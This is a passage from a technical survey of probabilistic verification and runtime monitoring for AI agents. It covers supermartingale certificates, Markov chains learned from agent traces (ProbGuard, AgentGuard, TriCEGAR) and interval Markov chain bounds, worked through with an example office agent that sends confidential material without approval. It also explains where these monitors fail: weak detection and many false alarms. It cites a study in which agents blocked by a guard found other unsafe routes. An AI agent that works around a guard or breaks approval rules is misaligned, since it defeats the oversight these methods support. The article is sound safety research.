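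If the figure is above the limit, the program collects paths to unsafe states until their total probability exceeds the limit, then checks whether this counterexample is real. The counterexample can be false because the environment rules out one of the paths, or because the policy would choose a different action somewhere along it. It can also be false because the paths begin in different starting states, so their combined probability does not apply to any single start. The program then adds a condition that separates the wrongly merged states and repeats the calculation. The number of real states is finite, so the process must end. Unlike Bacci and Parker's method, it has no limit on the horizon.

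Vinzent and colleagues tested the program on 32 combinations of task and policy, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, and 16 runs finished. For one policy that stacks four blocks, the program placed the violation probability between 0.37 and 0.41 in 18 seconds. For a larger network on the same task, it took about two hours to reach a range of 0.17 to 0.19. None of the runs for the four policies on a transport task finished, and their ranges were still 0.1 to 1 when time or memory ran out.

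In ten of the 16 completed runs, the method found a violation probability of at least 0.95, and the lowest upper bound in any run was 0.19. The tasks are hazardous by design, with blocks that fall at random, so these high probabilities are not a fault of the method. But they make the experiments much better evidence that the method can expose a dangerous policy than that it can certify a low risk, such as 1%.

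Vinzent and colleagues also tried five ordinary model checkers, which together solved only one of the 32 cases. This doesn't settle how well querying the network would have worked, because they wrote the neural network into the model itself, whereas Gross's program calls it from outside. But they describe listing all the states as infeasible for all their tasks.

### Certificates that avoid listing states

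Another approach is to find a function that assigns a number to every state and prove that the number never rises on average. Such a quantity is a *supermartingale*, and a function that proves a property of the system this way is a *supermartingale certificate*.

The office agent has a simple one. Give each pair of chain state and monitor state the value 0.5 if the monitor is in "clear", 0.7 if it is in "pending", and 1 if it is in "violation", except that a finished agent without a violation gets 0. From (work, pending), the average value after the next move is

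0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.69,

which is below 0.7. The averages from (work, clear) and (read, pending) are 0.49 and 0.67, also below the present values of 0.5 and 0.7. After an approval or a permitted send, the value stays at 0.5. A run that begins in (work, clear) therefore starts at 0.5 and can never have a higher value on average. Violations have the value 1, so their probability is at most 0.5.

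The true probability is 17/42, or about 0.405. The certificate gives a weaker answer, but checking it doesn't require solving any equations. The exact risks also form a certificate, in which each value equals the average of the values that come next, and this certificate gives exactly 17/42.

The general rule is *Ville's inequality*. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches β is at most 1/β. Dividing the office values by 0.5 gives a starting value of 1 and a violation value of 2, so the probability of a violation is at most one half.

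For systems that must also reach a goal, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) states the matching guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − 1/β, the system reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state. The value must fall on average, because otherwise the system could run forever without reaching the goal. *VeRecycle* (2025) explains that this condition may fail only in the target area.

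With infinitely many states, the condition has to hold at every point of a continuous region, and a suitable function is hard to find by hand. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to serve as the certificate. Their method can verify an existing policy with no limit on the horizon, and they tested it on three control tasks.

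Training tests the condition only at sampled points, so it can't prove that the condition holds elsewhere. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) adds a step that computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output over whole regions of states. This gives the analyst a second neural network to verify, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods move the work of verification rather than remove it.

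### Testing a certificate while the system runs

The average in the certificate's condition is computed from the model. If the real system behaves differently, the condition and the guarantee may both fail. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, by Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), presents a test for detecting this from a single run. The test keeps a running total that can take any non-negative value, so it is not a finite automaton.

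The total works like a gambler's money. It starts at 1, and before each step the test can bet part of it that the certificate's value will change by more than the condition allows. While the condition holds, no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the total then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of going off falsely, however long the system runs.

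In one example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot steps forward with probability 3/4 and slips back with probability 1/4. The test bets on slips, losing a quarter of its stake on each forward step and winning three quarters of it on each slip, so the bet is fair under these probabilities. If a slope raises the chance of slipping to one half, the test gains a quarter of its stake per step on average. A long excess of slips sets off the alarm, but a single slip does not.

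How well the test works depends on the size of the change. When a simulated building lost 12% of its heating, the best version of the test raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. When a controller lost 5% of its feedback, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but no version raised an alarm in more than 19 of 50 runs. When the certificates were neural networks and the test checked only whether the value rose on average, the best version raised alarms in 43% of runs under altered conditions.

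The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate still holds. An alarm also doesn't mean that the system has become unsafe, since another way of proving safety might still work. The delay would also be a problem for short tasks. A run of the office agent averages about 15 moves, so it would usually end long before a test that needs hundreds of observations could raise an alarm.

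### What happens without a model

Even a small error in the model can change the answer. Suppose the model of the office says that a read leads to approval with probability 0.3, but the real staff approve with probability 0.1, and the agent goes back to work in the remaining cases. The real violation probability is then 21/46, or about 0.457, instead of 0.405. The original calculation was exact for the model, but the model had the wrong approval probability.

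A language model agent that browses live websites and talks to people may have no environment model to correct, because nobody has a list of the replies a customer might send or their probabilities. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that methods which need explicit, finite models are impractical in open-ended settings, and that training a policy first and verifying it afterwards is brittle when the environment keeps changing. Marzari and colleagues likewise report that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and they list history-dependent policies as an open problem.

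The number of states is a further obstacle. An office agent that is still running after 15 steps has done one of four things at each step, so there are up to 4¹⁵ possible histories, or more than a billion. In the Stock Market test, Llama 3.2 took about one second per state. At that speed, querying an agent that remembers its whole trace would take 34 years for the histories of length 15 alone. A language model also reads the emails, which can differ between histories with the same labels.

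This objection seems right for agents of that kind, and there is little published evidence against it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of work on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, found no study in its collection that applied this sort of model checking to the plans of language model agents. The tests described above did check language model policies, but only in small games.

Defenders of the method can reply that many settings are narrower than the open web. A company can build a test office with a fixed set of mailboxes, simulated tools and scripted colleagues whose replies have known probabilities. It can also restrict what the agent remembers. If the office agent's prompt contained only its latest step and whether a read was pending, five queries would cover every situation that could affect the risk, which is settled once the agent has finished or broken the rule. The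 agent would need to report its action probabilities or use a fixed seed, and the check would have to be repeated after any change to the model or the prompt.

The guarantee within such a sandbox is as good as any in the previous section. It carries over to real use if the deployed system is equally restricted, as it might be for an agent that moves a payment through a fixed sequence of forms. But an agent that can see only two facts about its situation could hardly do general office work, and giving it more to read makes the number of states explode again. For agents that do general office work, a sandbox is more useful for finding faults. If an agent sends something without approval in the test office, developers have found an input on which the policy goes wrong, but a low violation probability there doesn't establish a low one in a real office.

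Delgrange hopes to widen the range of settings that people can model by having language models write environment models in a model checker's input language, test them against a specification, and revise them as new observations come in. This is a research agenda, with no experiments so far. His example of a warehouse robot shows the difficulty. The robot's model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there.

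## Learning a Markov chain from traces and checking it

A company with no model of its office and no access to its agent's action probabilities usually still has logs of the agent working with real mailboxes and colleagues. These logs record the combined result of the agent's choices and other people's replies, so an analyst can estimate the chain without separating the two. If the logs contain 500 confidential reads and an external send came straight after 50 of them, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.1.

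Once the chain is learned, the exact calculation works as before. The same chain gives the chance of a violation within 20 steps or 200, under the office rule or another rule, and a rough estimate of what would change if staff approved more requests. It also gives a risk for every state, so a program that follows the agent can raise an alarm several steps before a violation, which isn't possible from a count of the runs that broke the rule. Because the chain combines moves from different runs, it can also give a probability for a violation that no logged run contains.

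Several recent systems rely on this argument. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses one state machine built from logs to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop failing runs early. These tasks otherwise need separately trained models. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives several common reliability scores from one fitted chain, and *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a chain to predict when an agent will become unsafe.

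The fullest example is ProbGuard, which Wang, Sun, Poskitt and Wei first presented in *Pro2Guard* (2025) and then revised and renamed in 2026.

### Counting moves and smoothing the counts

An agent's full situation, including every email it has read, almost never repeats, so an analyst cannot count how often one situation leads to another. ProbGuard instead describes each step by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, or *predicates*, which it takes from the rule being checked. For its rule that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for long while the stove is on, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether a time limit has passed. These three predicates give at most 2³ = 8 states. A developer specifies which moves between states are possible.

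The program then counts the moves in the traces and estimates each probability as

P̂(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + α) / (n(s) + m(s) · α),

where n(s, s′) is the number of moves from *s* to *s′*, n(s) is the number of all moves out of *s*, and m(s) is the number of different moves out of *s* that the developer allows. With α = 0 this is the plain observed frequency. ProbGuard's default is α = 1, which amounts to pretending that every allowed move has happened once more than it did. This is *Laplace smoothing*.

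Smoothing matters most for moves that are missing from the logs. Suppose the office agent sends straight after a read with probability 0.1, and the logs contain 20 reads. The chance that none of them leads straight to a send is 12%. The plain frequency would then be 0, and the model checker would treat the most direct violation as impossible. With smoothing and three allowed moves, the estimate is 1/23, or about 0.04.

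The correction can also add estimated risk when the logs show none. If three moves are allowed after a read and the logs contain only two reads, neither of which led to a send, smoothing puts the probability of a send at 1/5. A monitor that tolerates a 10% risk would raise an alarm on the next read solely because of the added counts. The logs need at least seven reads without a send before the estimate falls to 10%.

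### From a risk estimate to an alarm

While the agent runs, ProbGuard identifies the agent's current state and looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from there. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard intervenes. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, it intervenes when the predicted risk exceeds 10%.

In an example from Wang and Sun, a robot must never run a microwave with a fork inside. The risk estimated from the learned chain is 4% when the task starts and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. With a 5% risk limit, the alarm therefore comes after the robot puts the fork in but before it switches the microwave on. A guard that reacted only when the microwave was running with the fork inside would act too late.

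Some rules set a deadline, such as "every confidential read gets an approval within K steps". ProbGuard checks these with a monitor that counts down. The monitor starts in "idle". A confidential read moves it to "wait(K)", and each later step without an approval lowers the number by one. An approval returns it to "idle". If the next step after "wait(0)" has no approval, the monitor enters "violation" and stays there. The monitor has K + 3 states.

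The published countdown allows one step too many. With K = 2, the trace read, work, work, approval moves the monitor through wait(2), wait(1) and wait(0) and back to idle, even though the approval comes three steps after the read. The extra step hardly matters for a deadline of 100 steps, but one of ProbGuard's traffic rules has a deadline of two steps.

ProbGuard combines the learned chain with this monitor into a product chain, as in the exact calculation, and uses the model checker PRISM to compute the probability of never reaching a violation pair. One traffic rule requires a car to start moving within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, after the light turns green and the way is clear. Its monitor has 103 states. In the household tests, a fresh calculation took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Storing the answers in advance cut the delay to under 50 milliseconds for chains of up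 to 32 states.

### What the alarms prevented and what they cost

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. They learned each task's chain from 30 traces. In "stop" mode, ProbGuard ends the run at the first alarm. In "reflect" mode, it adds the rule, the current state and the risky move to the agent's prompt as a warning, then lets the agent continue.

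For comparison, the last column below gives the share of unsafe runs that would remain if someone cancelled runs at random until completion fell to the same level.

| Setting | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe with random cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Stop, threshold 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Stop, threshold 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| Stop, threshold 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
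| Stop, threshold 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Reflect, threshold 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

In its strictest setting, ProbGuard reduced unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 59.38% to 10.42%. Without a monitor, the two figures add up to 100%, so each run apparently counted as either unsafe or completed. If so, ProbGuard stopped about 87% of runs, and more than half of those would have finished safely.

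The alarms did better than chance at every threshold, but only slightly at 0.3. Re-prompting was the better use of them. It left 14.07% of runs unsafe with 47.74% of tasks completed, where random cancelling would have left about 33% unsafe. The 80.4% task completion given for this setting in the paper's summary is 47.74% divided by the 59.38% completed without a monitor. The 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites from this experiment is also relative to the unmonitored agent.

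The driving tests used Apollo, a simulated self-driving system built from neural networks and hand-written rules, with no language model. Wang and Sun measured how early the alarm came in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, and how often it went off in safe runs.

At a threshold of 0.3, there were no false alarms. The warning came more than six seconds ahead in four scenarios and less than one second ahead in the other three, with a minimum of 0.01 seconds. The false alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The paper's longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, came at 0.7, but it is uninformative to a driver because the alarm also went off in every safe run. The warning for the same collision at 0.3 came 12.57 seconds ahead, which is the more useful figure.

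The high false alarm rates are not surprising, because the scenarios were designed to make cars break the law and the chains learned from them contain a lot of risk. In a left-turn test, the chain gave a slow car a 47% risk of collision even with no priority vehicle or pedestrian ahead, so the car's probability of staying safe was 0.53, already below 0.7.

Wang and Sun also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier system that warns when measurements such as speed or distance come close to breaking a rule. ProbGuard at 0.3 warned earlier than REDriver at its most sensitive setting in two scenarios, at the same time in two, and later in three. To decide which system is better, we would also need REDriver's false alarm rate at that setting.

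### How many traces a guarantee needs

The ProbGuard papers describe a PAC guarantee for the learned chain, based on 2020 theorems about learned Markov chains. Wang and Sun calculate how many traces it needs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and the number depends on what the guarantee has to cover.

The weaker guarantee covers the probability that a run from the start ends in a violation. It uses plain frequencies and needs 185 to 1,016 traces for the driving chains. An analyst would also need 185 runs to estimate the violation rate by counting, without a chain. The guarantee does not cover the risk from a state in the middle of a run, which ProbGuard uses to trigger its alarms. If three of 185 traces pass through a state, the estimate for that state is based on only those three traces.

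The stronger guarantee covers the chance of reaching any set of states from any state. It is difficult to provide because a tiny error in one transition probability can produce a large error in the chance of reaching the set. Suppose that in every control cycle a car arrives with probability 0.00001, crashes with probability 0.00001, and otherwise drives on, so it eventually crashes with probability 1/2. If an analyst estimates the two probabilities as 0.000015 and 0.000005, each is wrong by only five in a million, but the estimated chance of a crash is 1/4. The small errors have a large effect because the car stays in the same state for tens of thousands of cycles, and they accumulate over those cycles.

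The *conditioning number* measures this amplification. For a given target, such as "crash", take all the states from which reaching the target is possible but not certain. Find the smallest number of steps ℓ within which a run has some chance of leaving this group from every state in it, whether by reaching the target or by losing the chance to. Let *c* be the lowest of these chances. Then

error in the probability of reaching the target < (ℓ / c) · η,

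where η is the largest total error in the probabilities of moves out of any single state. The conditioning number is the value of ℓ/c for the worst target. For the car, ℓ = 1 and c = 0.00002, so the number is 50,000. The total error η is 0.00001, which gives a bound of 0.5 on an error that is really 0.25.

The number of visits required to each state grows with the square of the conditioning number. Wang and Sun measured conditioning numbers of 10⁷ to 10⁸ for their driving chains, in which the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. For a conditioning number of 10⁷, the bound requires more than 10¹⁴ visits to each state, which would take over 380,000 years at ten control cycles per second. They therefore gave up the stronger guarantee for driving and used plain frequencies, which again assign probability zero to any move missing from the traces.

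Household tasks move forward from step to step, and their conditioning numbers were between 1 and 481. The paper estimates that 530 to about 100,000 traces are needed. The upper figure looks too low, because with a conditioning number of 481 the paper's formula requires at least 12 million visits to each state. Each of the 100,000 household runs would have to visit every state more than 120 times on average.

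Both experiments used 30 traces per chain. Wang and Sun say that this is too few for certification, and that they wanted to know whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data. They could answer that question without a guarantee because they measured what happened when the alarms were on. But the probabilities the monitor displayed were estimates with no certified bound on their error.

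Even with more traces, the stronger guarantee would require a correct list of possible moves. If the developer leaves out a move that can happen, its estimated probability stays at zero however many traces are collected. The original theorem also chooses α separately for each state, so that smoothing adds at most a tenth to the sampling error. ProbGuard fixes α at 1, which makes little difference after thousands of visits to a state but a large one after two. The guarantee also assumes that the agent moves between the chosen states like a Markov chain. Wang and Sun note that it does not cover errors from badly chosen predicates.

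### Whether the guarantee covers the product

ProbGuard tests whether it has enough traces by checking the learned chain alone, before combining it with a countdown monitor. Part of the guarantee carries over to the product. Each product state pairs a chain state with a monitor state, and its moves have the same probabilities as the chain's, so the errors in single moves are no larger than before. But the product has its own conditioning number, which can be much worse than the chain's.

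Suppose a car is waiting at a light that has just turned green, and in each cycle it stays put with probability 0.99. In the chain alone, the car eventually moves with probability 1, and the result is the same if the 0.99 is estimated as 0.98. In the product with the 100-step countdown, a violation requires 101 further cycles without moving. The true probability of a violation is 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 0.36, but the estimate gives 0.98¹⁰¹, or about 0.13. An error of 0.01 in the transition probability therefore causes an error of about 0.23 in the violation probability.

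To certify the product, an analyst would therefore have to compute the product's conditioning number and collect enough traces for that number. The number of traces needed will differ from one monitor to the next. The 2020 theorems also show that no method can learn, from finitely many traces, a chain that is accurate for every rule in linear temporal logic at once. So although one learned chain can produce answers to many questions, a guarantee has to be worked out for particular rules or a restricted class of them.

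The states may also be too coarse for the monitor. Suppose half of an office agent's runs are work, send, work, finish, and the other half are work, read, work, finish. No run breaks the office rule. In a chain with one state per label, a quarter of the moves out of "work" go to "send", a quarter go to "read", and half go to "finish". The product of this chain with the office monitor has a violation probability of 1/9, because both kinds of run share one "work" state. The chain allows a send while a read is pending, which this agent never does. Joining moves from different runs can therefore produce false risks as well as reveal real ones.

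A simple remedy is to run the monitor over each logged trace first, then count moves between pairs of chain state and monitor state. In the example, "work" with a pending read now always leads to "finish", and the violation probability is 0. If the probabilities are plain frequencies and every trace runs to the end, the violation probability from the start always equals the share of traces that broke the rule, so the weaker guarantee applies again. The counts also cover more states, with fewer visits to each. With a 103-state countdown, 30 traces would provide little data for each pair. The analyst must also recount the logs for each new rule, but this takes little computation.

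### How interventions change the agent

ProbGuard learns its Markov chain from runs without a monitor and does not update it after deployment. This is not a problem in stop mode, because the chain predicts what the agent would do without intervention, and the monitor does not intervene before the first alarm.

In reflect mode, the agent continues with a warning in its prompt, which none of the traces contained. The household results give a rough estimate of how much this changes its behaviour. Both modes used a threshold of 0.9, so about 87% of runs in each should have received at least one alarm. About 13% of those runs became unsafe with warnings, compared with about 44% that would have done so without a monitor. For an agent that has just received a warning, the chain learned from the original traces would overstate the risk about threefold on average.

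Overstating the risk leads to more warnings, which might partly explain why about 38% of runs in reflect mode ended without completing the task or becoming unsafe. However, this group would also include runs in which the agent correctly abandoned a dangerous task.

The error can also go the other way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey, describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The survey cautions that nobody has yet replicated this result. If it holds more widely, a chain learned before the guard existed would be based on few examples of those routes, since the agents had no reason to take them.

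A developer could add one bit to the state to record whether the agent has received a warning, then collect new traces with the monitor switched on. This is the same fix as for a policy that behaves differently after its first attempt. The new chain would describe the agent together with that particular monitor. Changing the threshold or the wording of the warning would change the agent's behaviour again, so the developer would need more traces.

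### Updating the model while the agent runs

The model can also be updated while the agent runs. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a program that records each of the agent's actions, updates a model after every one, and repeatedly passes the model to Storm. If a calculated probability crosses a limit, the program can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

The model is a Markov decision process, not a Markov chain. Its actions are the agent's tools, and its probabilities describe the outcomes of using them, such as whether a test suite passes. The main example is RepairAgent, a language model agent that fixes software bugs. Koohestani suggests giving up on a bug when the probability of success gets too low or the expected number of remaining steps gets too high.

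Continuous updating lets the model follow an agent whose behaviour changes, including in response to alarms, but with plain counts it follows slowly. Suppose the office agent has made 1,000 confidential reads and sent straight afterwards in 100 cases, and then starts doing so half the time. After another 100 reads, the estimate has risen only from 0.10 to about 0.14. Dropping old records would speed this up but leave less data for each estimate. The PAC guarantees above do not cover this case, because they assume that all traces come from one unchanging chain.

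The published evidence for AgentGuard is a working prototype and the RepairAgent illustration. Koohestani reports no measurements of how accurately the program predicts failures or how many it prevents. Developers also have to define the states by hand.

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. Its program builds a decision tree from the yes-or-no questions that best predict which tool the agent will use next, and each leaf becomes a state. The program does not smooth its counts, and it leaves out any move it has not observed. This suits its other task of spotting unusual runs, but checking the model can't reveal a violation whose moves have never appeared in the logs.

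A more basic weakness of the program's risk calculation is that it computes the lowest possible probability of failure over all the ways the agent might choose its tools, and can raise an alarm when this number is too high. The lowest probability is the most optimistic one, although Koohestani and colleagues describe such figures as conservative indicators of risk. The office agent could always avoid a violation by never sending anything, so its lowest probability of a violation is 0 and the alarm would not go off, even though the agent in the exact calculation broke the rule in about 40% of runs. To get that 40% from a decision process, an analyst must add back how often the agent actually chooses each tool.

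Koohestani and colleagues tested whether *TriCEGAR* could detect unusual runs, rather than rule violations. They generated 1,000 ordinary traces of random file operations and 1,000 with planted anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an unusual balance of reads and writes. The program detected both kinds, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance of reads and writes. They think some learned states combine different patterns of behaviour, and they have not yet built the step that would split those states.

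## Bounds that hold for every chain consistent with the data

The programs in the previous section estimate one chain and then treat its probabilities as correct, whether an estimate comes from 20 reads or 20,000. A more cautious analyst can consider every chain consistent with the logs and report the highest violation probability among them. If the true chain is in that set, its violation probability cannot exceed the reported figure.

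An *interval Markov chain* describes such a set. It has the states of an ordinary chain but gives a range for each transition probability. Any choice of probabilities within the ranges is allowed, as long as those out of each state add up to 1.

### From counts to ranges

Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 complete runs of the office agent, and the frequencies happen to match the true probabilities. The logs then contain 10,000 moves from "work", of which 2,000 lead to a send, and 2,000 moves from "read", of which 200 lead to a send. The standard way to turn such counts into ranges treats each move as a coin toss that either leads to a given state or does not (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*).

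A simple formula for the range is Hoeffding's inequality. If someone tosses a coin *n* times, with *n* fixed in advance, the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than

ε = √(ln(2/γ) / 2n)

with probability at most γ. The office chain has seven unknown probabilities, four for the moves from "work" and three for the moves from "read". To be 95% confident in all seven ranges together, the analyst gives each an error probability of γ = 0.05/7. The chance that at least one range is wrong is at most the sum of the seven error probabilities, or 5%, even if the errors are related. This is the *union bound*.

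With these numbers, ε is about 0.017 for moves from "work" and 0.038 for moves from "read". The probability of a send therefore lies between 0.183 and 0.217 after work, and between 0.062 and 0.138 after a read. Schnitzer and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the count and are usually narrower.

The 95% confidence level applies to the whole set of chains, so it covers every rule the analyst checks on them. The bounds are valid for every rule, but for some rules they may be too wide to be useful. This is consistent with the earlier result that no method can learn a chain accurate for every rule from finitely many traces.

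### Finding the worst chain

*Robust value iteration* finds the highest violation probability. It works like the finite-horizon calculation, except that each round uses whichever probabilities within the ranges maximize each pair's average risk.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a fast way to pick the transition probabilities that produce the highest violation probability. The method first gives every successor its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remainder to the riskiest successor up to its limit, then to the next riskiest, and so on. After a read, the lowest values are 0.262 for approval, 0.062 for a send and 0.562 for work, which leaves 0.113. A send is the riskiest, so it rises to its limit of 0.138. The remaining 0.038 goes to work, which reaches 0.600, and approval stays at 0.262. Starting with the safest successor instead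 gives the lowest violation probability.

For the 1,000 runs, this puts the office agent's violation probability between 0.310 and 0.504, and the true value is 0.405. With 30 runs, the number Wang and Sun used for each household chain, the upper bound is about 0.98.

Counting the runs that broke the rule would give a tighter range here. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of breaking the rule between about 0.36 and 0.45. The interval chain is still useful for bounding the risk from the state (work, pending) or under a new rule.

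Small errors can still have large effects. If the car in the earlier example has a 5 to 15 in a million chance of arriving at each step, and the same range for crashing, its probability of eventually crashing could be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. The conditioning number bounds this effect for the worst possible target, while robust value iteration calculates it for the rule being checked.

The iteration approaches the highest risk from below, so a program that stops too early understates it. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) recount in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that popular model checkers had this weakness until about a decade ago, even for known probabilities. Sound programs also run a second iteration that approaches the highest risk from above, and stop when the two values are close.

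### One unknown probability in two pairs

In the product chain, the agent's probability of sending after work appears in both (work, clear) and (work, pending). Robust value iteration picks the worst probabilities for each pair separately, so it can give this single probability two different values.

To see the effect, suppose only one thing about the office agent is unknown. After work, it works again with probability 0.5, finishes with probability 0.1, sends with probability *u*, and reads with probability 0.4 − *u*, where *u* is between 0.1 and 0.3. The original agent had *u* = 0.2. Write *v* for the value of *u* used in (work, pending). With *x*, *y* and *r* as before for the risks from (work, clear), (work, pending) and (read, pending), the equations are

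x = 0.5x + (0.4 − u)r + ux

y = 0.5y + (0.4 − v)r + v

r = 0.3x + 0.1 + 0.6y

The first gives x = ar, where a = (0.4 − u)/(0.5 − u), and the second gives y = (0.8 − 2v)r + 2v. Putting both into the third gives

r = (0.1 + 1.2v) / (0.52 + 1.2v − 0.3a).

If the agent has a single sending probability, then v = u and the result simplifies to

x = 1 − 0.1 / (0.14 + 0.38u − 1.2u²).

This is highest where 0.38u − 1.2u² is highest, at u = 0.38/2.4, or about 0.158.

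| Send probability in (work, clear) | Send probability in (work, pending) | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.398 |
| 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.412 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.405 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.315 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.527 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.224 |

With one fixed *u*, the violation probability therefore lies between 0.315 and 0.412. With separate choices, it lies between 0.224 and 0.527.

The gap arises because more sending has opposite effects in the two pairs. When no read is pending, a send is harmless and replaces a read that could lead to a violation, but when a read is pending, the send is itself a violation. The worst separate choices are therefore few sends in the first pair and many in the second. Because *a* falls as *u* rises and *r* rises with *v*, the extremes lie at the ends of the range. With a single *u* for both pairs, the two effects oppose each other and the maximum lies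 inside the range. Checking only *u* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.3 would give a maximum of 0.398, which is too low.

The wider bound is sound because the chains with separate choices include every chain with a single *u*, which is the case where the two choices are equal. It is loose because no chain with a single *u* has a violation probability above 0.412.

### Fixed and changing probabilities

Researchers have long given interval Markov chains two meanings. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes an imperfect description of one fixed chain from a process whose probabilities can be chosen afresh as it runs. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* that both meanings give the same highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a given state of the interval chain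 itself.

In the office, this covers whether the agent ever makes an external send, approved or not. Only the run up to the first send matters, so "work" needs only one copy, and the probability lies between 0.565 and 0.756 under either meaning. The office rule, however, depends on what happened earlier, and its fixed-*u* range is narrower.

However, 0.527 is the exact maximum violation probability for an agent whose chance of sending can vary between 0.1 and 0.3 during a run. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves the general result for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. If the probabilities can change at every step in response to the current state and action, the worst case is the same as if each state and action had one fixed distribution, chosen independently of the others. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*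 (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) similarly lets the probabilities depend on the whole history when it combines an interval model with an automaton.

For AI agents, the second meaning is often more realistic. A language model with an unapproved read in its history might well send less often, or more often if the record contains something useful to send. A bound of 0.412 would then rest on a false assumption.

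The analyst must then also count moves between pairs, as for a single learned chain. If the agent's sending probability depends on whether a read is pending, the overall frequency of sends after work mixes two probabilities, and a range around it may contain neither. Counting by pair gives each probability its own range. The choices are independent in that case, so the looseness disappears, although each range is wider.

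Separate counts can also show that the two probabilities differ. If the two ranges do not overlap, the analyst can reject the assumption of a single *u*, but overlapping ranges do not prove that the probabilities are equal.

### Why the tighter bound is harder to compute

When the ranges for different states are independent, researchers call the set of chains *rectangular*. Robust value iteration relies on this independence because it makes the best choice for each pair separately. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, such a method works only for rectangular sets. Suilen and colleagues list the calculation for other sets as NP-hard, even when the policy is fixed.

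The office agent is easy because it has only one unknown, and its formula has a single peak. With dozens of unknowns, the formula is a ratio of large polynomials that can have many peaks. Bart and colleagues describe an existing search method that improves its answer step by step but may stop at a peak that is not the highest. Such a search can find a chain that breaks a safety limit, but it cannot certify that none exists.

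An analyst can get closer to the tight bound by splitting the range of *u* into pieces, computing the looser bound for each, and taking the largest. The bound is 0.477 for *u* between 0.1 and 0.2 and 0.451 for *u* between 0.2 and 0.3, so the violation probability is at most 0.477. Four equal pieces lower the bound to 0.445, and twenty lower it to 0.419, close to the true maximum of 0.412. The number of calculations grows quickly with the number of unknowns, and five unknowns with twenty pieces each would require 3.2 million.

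Schnitzer and colleagues deal with a related case, where many transition probabilities depend on a few shared quantities. One of their examples is a Mars rover that communicates over two satellite channels of unknown reliability. The chance of successful communication differs from place to place, but engineers know how it depends on the two reliabilities. The program keeps only the combinations of reliabilities that fit every measured range, then uses them to calculate a narrower range for each transition probability.

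This was compared with separate ranges on the same 100,000 simulated runs, at 99.9% confidence. The separate ranges were already based on pooled counts for transitions known to have the same probability.

| Model | States | Bounds from separate ranges | Bounds using shared quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 39,028 | 0.745 to 0.906 (30 s) | 0.805 to 0.865 (40 s) |
| Mars rover | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 (92 s) | 0.488 to 0.515 (115 s) |

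The rover's bounds went from nearly useless to precise with only a little more computation. A finer version of the method narrowed the aircraft's bounds to between 0.814 and 0.858, but it took 353 seconds, and on the rover it timed out after two hours.

The method would not help with the office agent's *u*, because it narrows the ranges but still picks values separately within them. To use it, engineers must also know how the probabilities are related, which is plausible for radio channels but much less plausible for a language model's choices.

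### Moves that the logs do not contain

A range also represents the uncertainty about a move missing from the logs better than a smoothed estimate does. In the earlier example of 20 reads with no send straight afterwards, smoothing gave a probability of 1/23, or about 0.04. The Clopper–Pearson interval, with the same allowance for seven unknowns, runs from 0 to about 0.25. The analyst would need 561 reads without a send to lower the upper limit to 0.01. If the agent has never been in a state, Schnitzer and colleagues use the range 0 to 1 for every move out of it.

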